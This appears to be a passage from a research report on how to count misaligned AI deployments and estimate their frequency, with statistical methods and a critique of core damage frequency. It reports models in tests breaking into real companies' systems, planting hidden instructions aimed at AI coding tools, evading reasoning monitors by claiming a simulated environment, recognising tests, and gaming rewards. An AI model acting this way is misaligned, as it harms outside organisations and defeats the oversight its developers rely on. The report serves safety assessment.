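- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs of the same test and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped of its own accord when it realised that the target was real. In most of Anthropic's replays it carried on, so the company thinks the stop may have been luck.
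- An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has assessed this incident only in a preliminary way.

All three go down as disputed.

Irregular's environment affects the models' reach but not their grade. A sealed environment would have prevented harm to anyone outside, but the models would have had the same weights and disposition. If a model had stopped at the first good evidence that it was on the real internet, the incident would have been only a misconfiguration. Which company made the mistake doesn't affect the count, because the developer supplied the model and the assessor is counting the developer's deployments.

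All four incidents happened in testing before release, and two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, later reached customers. If the checkpoints that misbehaved are the ones that were released, the incidents are also evidence for the release-only count, even though only the full-exposure count includes the testing. Anthropic refers to its "production models" when it discusses the incidents, which suggests that the checkpoints are the same, but an assessor should confirm this.

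The Opus 4.6 checkpoint was not the version customers received. Anthropic used several early versions of Opus 4.6 internally, and this checkpoint may have been one of them.

### Safeguards switched off on purpose

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran their cyber tests without the usual cyber safeguards. A developer might fairly object that customers never get the model without them.

How to classify an incident recorded before release depends on what the testers removed. A blocking filter sits outside the model, so removing it doesn't change the model's disposition. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters therefore lower the released product's conditional catastrophe probability, but the weights stay in the count.

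Standing instructions are different because they change what the model tries to do. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its products could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A model that behaves badly only without its normal instructions is a weaker candidate for "misaligned" than one that behaves badly with them. Counting by checkpoint keeps GPT-5.6 Sol on the list as a possible case, with a note that the tested configuration was not the one on sale.

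The assessor should also check that the developer didn't deliberately make the model misbehave. METR understood that the persistent research model was neither helpful-only nor built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's models in the first three incidents had kept their safety training. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, and the model attacked simulated companies. Anthropic wanted to produce that tendency, and another AI model simulated the result of every action, so the attacks don't belong in any of the three counts.

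AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July raise the same question, but AISI had given its agents internet access, so the limit they crossed was the scope of the test. Of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from Sol. The actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

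AISI's general monitoring detected unusual network traffic. Mythos 5's main target, the maintainer of a software project, rejected its code. In a technical paper quoted by Willison, AISI describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. Even so, AISI called the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to.

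The attempts failed, so they did less damage, but that doesn't improve the grade. Both models are already on the list of misaligned models, so AISI's runs add an incident but no new model.

### The results under each rule

The first table classifies the incidents, counting the Hugging Face breach and the related attacks on OpenAI's systems as one. It omits others, such as the training-run incident of 20 September.

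| Incident | Stage | Access intended | Reach achieved | Narrowest rule that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model | Internal use, including an evaluation | Sandbox; results to Slack only | Public GitHub page | Internal-use |
| Hugging Face breach | Internal test | No direct internet access | 41 production servers, private code, OpenAI's own systems | Full-exposure |
| Mythos 5 in Irregular's environment | Test before release | No internet access | 15 systems and one company's database | Full-exposure |
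| Opus 4.7 in Irregular's environment | Test before release | No internet access | One company's production database | Full-exposure |
| Anthropic's research model | Test | No internet access | One company's application | Full-exposure |
| Early Opus 4.6 checkpoint | Test before release | No internet access | Outside organisations' systems | Full-exposure |
| AISI's July runs | Outside evaluation | Internet access within the scope of the test | Real people and organisations; attempts failed | Full-exposure |

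Under this classification, the release-only count includes no incidents, the internal-use count includes one, and the full-exposure count includes seven. From these counts alone, an assessor would conclude that nearly all the danger lies in testing.

The second table counts misaligned models. "Yes" means that the evidence of misalignment is clear and the rule covers some use of the model. "Possible" means that either the misalignment or the use is in doubt.

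| Checkpoint | Evidence | Release-only | Internal-use | Full-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model, before the pause | Clear | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model, retrained and restored | Disputed | No | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI's persistent research model | Clear | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's other internal-only model | Disputed | No | Possible; use unknown | Possible |
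| GPT-5.6 Sol | Disputed | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Mythos 5 (same weights as Fable 5) | Clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Disputed | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic's research model | Disputed | No | Possible; use unknown | Possible |
| Early Opus 4.6 checkpoint | Disputed | No | Possible; use unknown | Possible |
| **Total** | | **1 to 3** | **3 to 9** | **3 to 9** |

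Including internal use makes the largest change, tripling both ends of the range. Extending the rule to full exposure adds six incidents but no models, because staff or customers also used every model with clear evidence against it. If developers disclosed that staff never used the three models marked "use unknown", the upper end of the internal-use count would fall to six, while the full-exposure count would stay at nine.

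The minimums are also uncertain. If OpenAI's staff only studied the persistent research model and never relied on its work, the internal-use minimum falls to two. If the evidence on Sol is clear, every minimum rises by one. The restored long-task model and the persistent research model may share weights, since both are persistent OpenAI models that a few staff used at around the same time. An assessor should ask the company whether they do before counting both.

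### Why these cases aren't a sample

Dividing these totals by the number of models that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026 would not give a valid incident rate, because the list includes only cases that somebody looked for, found and chose to publish.

Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the company's earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found the January case, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

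The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as severe. This is a much better search than most developers have described. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed a model that quietly altered a safety experiment inside the company.

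Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have detected the behaviour. The live blocking monitors caught it reliably, but the offline monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because they accepted its claim that the environment was simulated. The worst of Anthropic's incidents was therefore also the one most likely to escape that type of check, and any correction for undetected cases has to allow for this.

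Companies also publish selectively. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub posting at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics. It also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face breach seemingly wouldn't have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois laws. If Arnold is right, those laws would let a company keep an incident of this size to itself. Every model in the second table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which reflects who has published detailed accounts more than whose models are safest.

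Cyber tests are over-represented as well, since six of the seven incidents come from them. Anthropic explains that such tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Failures in these tests also tend to be easy to notice, because they cause strange network traffic or complaints from victims. A coding agent that weakens a monitor during its ordinary work may cause neither.

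Some misaligned checkpoints never cause an incident, so a list of incidents would not include them. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun to game its rewards, and went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. As far as anyone has reported, the discarded checkpoints harmed nobody outside the company.

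## Estimating frequencies from the counts

An assessor can count misaligned models from published incidents, but has no reliable total number of models to divide that count by. A developer with a complete inventory could supply both numbers, though nobody appears to have published a frequency estimated this way for a real company. As a hypothetical example, a developer puts 12 models into internal use over two years, and three of them are misaligned. It releases eight models, one of which is misaligned, and holds back the other four, two of which are misaligned. For now, we assume that the developer recognises every misaligned model and never suspects an aligned one.

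### From a count to a rate

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events, k, divided by the exposure, T. Here the exposure is two years of the developer's operation, so the internal-use count of 3 gives 1.5 misaligned deployments a year, and the release-only count of 1 gives 0.5.

This division rests on the Poisson model, which applies when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the true rate is λ, then:

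probability of k events = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) ÷ k!

An assessor who knows k and T can find the λ that makes the observed count most likely. The logarithm of the formula is k ln λ − λT, plus terms that don't depend on λ. Its slope is k/λ − T, which is zero when λ = k/T.

A frequency estimated from counts is a single number that doesn't show how much of it is due to chance. Jackson and colleagues point out that work on catastrophic AI risk typically handles such uncertainty through narrative or by exploring several scenarios. Safety tests have a similar weakness. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Benchmarks sometimes present these proportions as probabilities, usually without a confidence interval.

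The Gamma–Poisson method gives the interval. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a distribution of the rates that seem plausible before anyone looks at the record. If the prior is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b, then after k events in time T the updated distribution is also gamma, with shape a + k and rate parameter b + T. In effect, the prior adds imaginary events (a) and imaginary time (b) to the record.

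The Jeffreys prior adds half an event and no time. It suits an assessor with little earlier evidence, because it has a weak influence on the result and gives the same answer whether the assessor works in months or years. The updated distribution is Gamma(k + ½, T), with an average of (k + ½)/T. For the invented developer it gives these figures:

| | Release-only count | Internal-use count |
|---|---|---|
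| Misaligned models in two years | 1 | 3 |
| Simple rate, k/T | 0.5 a year | 1.5 a year |
| Average with the Jeffreys prior | 0.75 a year | 1.75 a year |
| 90% interval | 0.09 to 1.95 a year | 0.54 to 3.52 a year |

The intervals overlap, but the two true rates can be equal only if the developer never holds back a misaligned model. Every released model was in internal use first, so the difference between the counts is the number of misaligned models the developer held back. It held back two, a rate of one a year, with an interval of 0.29 to 2.77.

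The Poisson model is an approximation here because it works best when events are rare, and three in 12 is not rare. It also sets no upper limit on the rate, although a developer that introduces six models a year can't deploy more than six misaligned ones. An assessor can instead estimate the share of models that are misaligned and multiply by six. With the matching Jeffreys prior for a proportion, the 90 per cent interval is about 0.6 to 2.9 a year. This interval is narrower, but an assessor would draw much the same conclusion.

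### When nobody has seen a misaligned model

If none of the eight released models had been misaligned, it would be better to estimate how high the yearly rate could be without making that result surprising than to divide zero cases by two years. The division gives a rate of zero, and two years of experience is far too little to support that estimate.

Under the Poisson formula, the probability of no events is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the approximate 95 per cent upper bound is 3/T. Two years without a misaligned release therefore give an upper bound of 1.5 a year. At that level of confidence, we can't rule out a rate as high as the developer's actual rate for internal use.

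The Jeffreys prior gives a smaller upper bound, 1.92/T, or 0.96 a year, because it gives more weight to low rates. An assessor should state which bound an estimate uses, because when there are no events, the choice changes the result by more than a third.

The rule also shows how much experience a strong claim would need. An assessor would need 300 years of clean records to show, from those records alone, that a developer deploys fewer than one misaligned model per century. Pooling ten developers' records would cut this to 30 years, but only if all ten had the same rate. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by counting would take three billion flight hours without such a failure.

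### What a release record hides

The developer's release record shows one misaligned model in eight. The full record shows how the developer got there:

| | Misaligned | Aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Held back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 9 | 12 |

A quarter of the models that entered internal use were misaligned. The tests and reviews before release caught two of the three misaligned models, but also held back two models that were fine. The release rate for misaligned models, 0.5 a year, is the internal rate of 1.5 a year multiplied by the one-third that screening missed.

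Another developer might make only one misaligned model in two years and release it. Both companies would have the same count of misaligned releases, but the first is much more likely to produce a misaligned model and depends heavily on catching it before release. If the first company's newer models became better at passing tests, its rate of misaligned releases could triple without any change in how it trained them. Two catches out of three also give only a very rough estimate of how good the screening is. The 90 per cent interval for the share caught, again with a Jeffreys prior, runs from about 24 to 94 per cent.

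A record of only released models would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled over its dishonesty and its tendency to exceed instructions. The model had improved at complex work, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that made the model useful may also have made it less likely to stop when it should.

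OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A list of releases therefore goes from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, and the failed model appears only as a gap in the numbering.

The evidence supports entering GPT-6.1 Astra in the internal-use count as "possible" at most. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That could describe a moderate decline rather than a settled disposition to act against OpenAI's intentions. The accounts of the cancellation also concern tests, so they don't establish whether staff relied on the model for practical work.

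Jain's comments suggest why held-back models deserve separate attention. In Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, she says OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applies an extremely high standard to those it gives users. A model could fail that standard and still be good enough for staff. Misaligned models would then be more common among those kept in-house than among those on sale, as in the example, where they make up one in two of the in-house models and one in eight of those on sale.

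### Different dangers before and after release

To turn these rates into a risk of catastrophe, the assessor needs a conditional catastrophe probability for each phase. Let a misaligned model have a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe through internal use, and a further 0.002 chance through its use by customers if the developer releases it. Both numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows which phase is more dangerous in reality. The calculation is:

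(1.5 × 0.001) + (0.5 × 0.002) = 0.0025 catastrophes a year

The released model appears in both terms because it passed through both phases. This doesn't count it twice, since each probability covers a different danger. Going through the three misaligned models one by one shows what happens when the assessor ignores a phase or uses one probability for everything:

| | Correct | Release-only | 0.002 for every model |
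|---|---|---|---|
| First held-back model | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Second held-back model | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Released model | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total for two years | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Average per year | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The release-only calculation gives 0.001 a year and misses 60 per cent of the risk because it leaves out the held-back models and the internal use of the model that customers eventually received.

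The shortcut of applying 0.002 to all three models gives 0.003 a year. An assessor who uses it treats the held-back models as if they had been released and leaves out the released model's time in internal use. These errors partly cancel, but the answer looks close only because of the numbers in this example. If the chance of catastrophe from internal use were 0.01, the correct total would be 0.016 a year, and the shortcut would still give 0.003. If the chance were 0.0001, the correct total would be 0.00115, and the shortcut would give more than twice that.

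The conditional probabilities will usually contribute more uncertainty than the counts. The interval for internal use spans a factor of about 6.5, whereas if experts placed the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01, that range would span a factor of 100. Murray and colleagues, who also have little data on actual harm, ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each step. They then run many simulations, each combining one value drawn from each range, to produce a distribution for the risk instead of a single figure. An assessor could use the same method here, but should draw the held-back and released models as separate groups so that the released group has the same value wherever it appears in a given simulation.

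### Better monitoring can raise the count

The invented developer has so far recognised every misaligned model. If it recognises only some of them, then:

observed rate = true rate × detection probability

With a detection probability of 0.6, three recorded models over two years imply five actual ones, or 2.5 a year. The correction matters even more when no models are recorded. The upper bound on the rate then rises from 3/T to 3/(T × detection probability), or from 1.5 to 2.5 a year in this example.

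Suppose the developer then improves both its training and its monitoring, so that the true rate of misaligned deployments falls from 2.5 to 2 a year and the detection probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The observed rate rises by 20 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.8 a year, even though the true rate has fallen by 20 per cent. The risk may fall by more than that, because staff who recognise a misaligned model sooner can withdraw it sooner. If this halves the chance that each misaligned model causes a catastrophe during internal use, from 0.001 to 0.0005, the annual risk from internal use falls from 0.0025 to 0.001.

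OpenAI may be going through something similar. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that after the summer's incidents the company introduced monitoring meant to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. Rai adds that OpenAI was reviewing its newer models' past actions and might find more incidents. These would raise the count for months that have already ended, so an assessor should record when the count was made as well as the period it covers.

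Detection can also get worse from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar to its predecessor's, which thezvi takes as a sign of losing ground because he expects tests to become more misleading. His worry is reasonable, though the quoted results don't show how much the detection probability fell. An assessor should at least not carry over the old model's figure unchanged.

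A developer could estimate the detection probability by deliberately training a few misaligned models and checking how many its reviewers identify. It could also ask two teams to review the same models separately. If the second team finds two of the three misaligned models the first team found, its detection probability is about two-thirds. Both methods probably overestimate the detection probability, because deliberate misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arose unintentionally, and two teams with the same tools will tend to miss the same well-hidden models.

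The formula ignores false alarms, which become important when most models are aligned. If reviewers recognise 60 per cent of misaligned models but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of aligned ones, three recorded cases among 12 models imply about 3.6 truly misaligned models, not the five that the formula gives. The corrected rate is 1.8 a year. An assessor who corrects only for missed cases will overstate the frequency whenever reviewers wrongly flag aligned models.

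### Twelve models may carry the evidence of five

Developers build new versions from old ones, reuse training data and keep the same graders, so a fault in one version makes the same fault more likely in related versions. The Poisson model doesn't account for this, because it assumes that misaligned models occur independently of one another.

Statisticians use a standard adjustment for grouped observations. If n models come in groups of m, and any two models in a group have correlation ρ, then:

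effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 12 models form three groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the divisor is 1 + (3 × 0.5), or 2.5, so the 12 models carry about as much information as 4.8 independent ones. They would count as 12 independent models if the correlation were zero, and as only three, one for each group, if it were perfect.

A developer that produces misaligned models in clusters may go several years without one and then deploy four in a few months. Clustering leaves the estimated rate at 1.5 a year but makes it less certain. A rough correction is to divide both the events and the exposure by 2.5 before using the Gamma–Poisson formula, which widens the 90 per cent interval from 0.54–3.52 to about 0.3–5.3. The upper bound for a two-year record with no misaligned models also rises by a factor of 2.5, from 1.5 to 3.75.

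The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and a single developer has too few groups of models to estimate it well. Records of which models were built on which are the best available substitute for an estimate. If OpenAI builds later models on the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, an assessor should group them with GPT-6.1 Astra, even if the later models pass their tests. Ideally, the assessor would also let each group have its own rate and estimate how widely those rates vary. Nuclear analysts use this hierarchical approach for data from several sources, but with three groups the answer would depend largely on the prior.

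### The case against core damage frequency

Safeguards can also depend on the hazard they protect against, and critics of core damage frequency consider its failure to account for this its main flaw. Analysts calculate the frequency by multiplying the rate of initiating events by the probability that the safeguards fail. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that analysts base this probability on how often the safeguards are out of service at an arbitrary time. They should instead use the probability that the safeguards fail when an event occurs, because the event itself may disable them.

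If a plant has one serious disturbance every ten years and its backup generators are out of service 1 per cent of the time, multiplying the two gives one damaged core per 1,000 years. But if one disturbance in 20 is a flood that also destroys the generators, the backup fails in about 6 per cent of disturbances, and the true frequency of core damage is nearly six times higher. Wortman and colleagues cite Fukushima Daiichi, where the disaster washed away 12 of 13 emergency diesel generators.

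In general:

true frequency = (average event rate × average chance that protections are down) + covariance

The covariance is positive if events tend to happen when protections are down, or tend to disable them. Wortman and colleagues argue that it can't be negative, because an event doesn't repair a broken pump, so the usual calculation is either right or too low. Nobody can measure any error, since that would require a record of many core damage accidents. Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop using the statistic and rely on prescriptive rules instead.

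The bias they describe is real, but they don't show that it is large. Analysts can also build known connections into their event trees, for instance by treating the flood and the loss of the generators as one event, but they can't do this for connections nobody has thought of.

The criticism applies less to a direct count of misaligned deployments. An assessor who observes three in two years gets a rate of 1.5 a year without multiplying a hazard by a chance of safeguard failure, so that rate doesn't contain this error. The error returns if the assessor estimates misaligned releases by multiplying the 1.5 by the chance that screening fails. Suppose that screening misses one-third of planted faults. The estimate is then 0.5 misaligned releases a year. But if one misaligned model in five recognises the tests and always passes, and screening misses one-third of the others, it will miss about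 47 per cent overall, and the rate will be 0.7.

The error could be much larger in the conditional catastrophe probability because a misaligned model, unlike a flood, can respond to its safeguards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes, among its routes to failure, a misaligned system that selectively avoids controls. If monitoring lapses 1 per cent of the time, a harmful action at a random moment has a 1 per cent chance of going unmonitored. A model with information about the lapses can wait for one before acting, and the chance then approaches 100 per cent.

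Outside events can also raise both factors of the risk formula at once. Kempkey and colleagues hypothesise that wars not involving great powers make hasty deployment of misaligned systems more likely and weaken people's ability to detect and respond to them. Suppose a developer spends half its time in calm conditions, with one misaligned deployment a year and a 0.001 chance of catastrophe from each. It spends the other half in a rush, with three a year and a 0.005 chance from each. Multiplying the average frequency, 2, by the average chance, 0.003, gives 0.006 catastrophes a year. Calculating the periods separately gives annual rates of 0.001 and 0.015, which average 0.008. The assessor can avoid this underestimate by weighting the chance of catastrophe by deployments instead of time.

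Wortman and colleagues' claim that the simple product is too low only partly applies here. AI developers often monitor their most capable models most strictly, so protections may be strongest where hazards are greatest. That would make the covariance negative and the simple product too high. The product would still be too low for a model that deliberately looks for gaps in the protections, and an assessor can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

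This is a good reason not to make a calculated frequency the only test a developer has to pass. A low estimate could reflect strong safeguards or a model that behaves well only where safeguards are strong. Carlucci and colleagues consider Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that doesn't need a rate. It maps who or what controls a system and looks for ways those controls could become unsafe. It could find the gap in monitoring that a misaligned model would wait for, but an assessor needs the count to know how often a developer deploys such a model.

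### Can changing models have a rate?

Wortman and colleagues also object that a core damage frequency may not exist. They define it as the average number of events per unit of time over an indefinitely long period. This average becomes steady only if the threats and protections do. Climate change alters the weather a plant faces, and engineers prevent a steady rate by continually finding and correcting faults.

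AI developers change faster than nuclear plants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and changed the rules for training in between. Gan assumes that the hazard rises with capability. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model's hazard without safety research is about 57 times the monthly limit that a regulator might impose. An average over earlier models would be a poor guide to the final model's hazard.

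Such a change would be hard to detect. If all three of the invented developer's misaligned models appeared in the second year, the rate might seem to have jumped from zero to three a year. But with a constant rate, three events would fall in the same year a quarter of the time, so we couldn't tell from the data whether the developer had got worse or had just been unlucky.

One reply is that k/T still describes the past correctly, since three misaligned deployments in two years average 1.5 a year whether or not the underlying rate was steady. The Poisson model also works with a changing rate if the assessor adds up the expected events instead of multiplying one rate by the time. Gan does this for catastrophes. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The same formula works for misaligned deployments. With expected numbers of 0.5 in the first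 year and 2.5 in the second, H is 3 and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent, the same as with 1.5 in each year. The objection therefore applies to forecasts, because the assessor has to decide which past models resemble the next one.

A shorter period covers models that are more alike but provides less evidence. The second year alone, with three events, gives an interval of about 1.1 to 7.0 events a year, almost twice as wide as the interval for both years with the same number of events. Splitting the record at major changes in capability or safeguards is better than splitting it at each new version, which would leave most periods with one model and no events.

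Developers could also predict a new model's behaviour from measurements taken before staff use it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 frontier models on behaviours that might precede a loss of control, then compares the scores with how often the models failed in contained scenarios. The scenarios, five in each of four areas of risk, simulated failures in which a model pursues misaligned aims while trying to evade monitoring. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84.

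This is encouraging because the relationship between traits and failures could stay stable while the failure rate changes. However, with only 13 models, a standard 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and similarities between models from the same developer would widen it. Both the scores and the failures come from tests, so a model that recognises tests could look safe on both and behave differently in actual use.

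To turn a test result into a frequency, an assessor also needs to know how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a test by how common that kind of request is in real use. In their example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting, the model would comply with about one self-harm request and seven hateful or toxic ones in every 100,000 requests of all kinds. For internal agents, the weights would come from logs of their tasks and permissions.

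OpenAI has tried something close to this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment on internal Codex traffic. These forecasts estimate how a given version behaves, whereas the deployment frequency depends on how many versions are misaligned. An assessor would therefore still have to decide how much bad behaviour makes a model misaligned. But if a developer recorded each forecast before internal use and later published what its monitors found, others could check whether the next model's behaviour can be predicted from past models.
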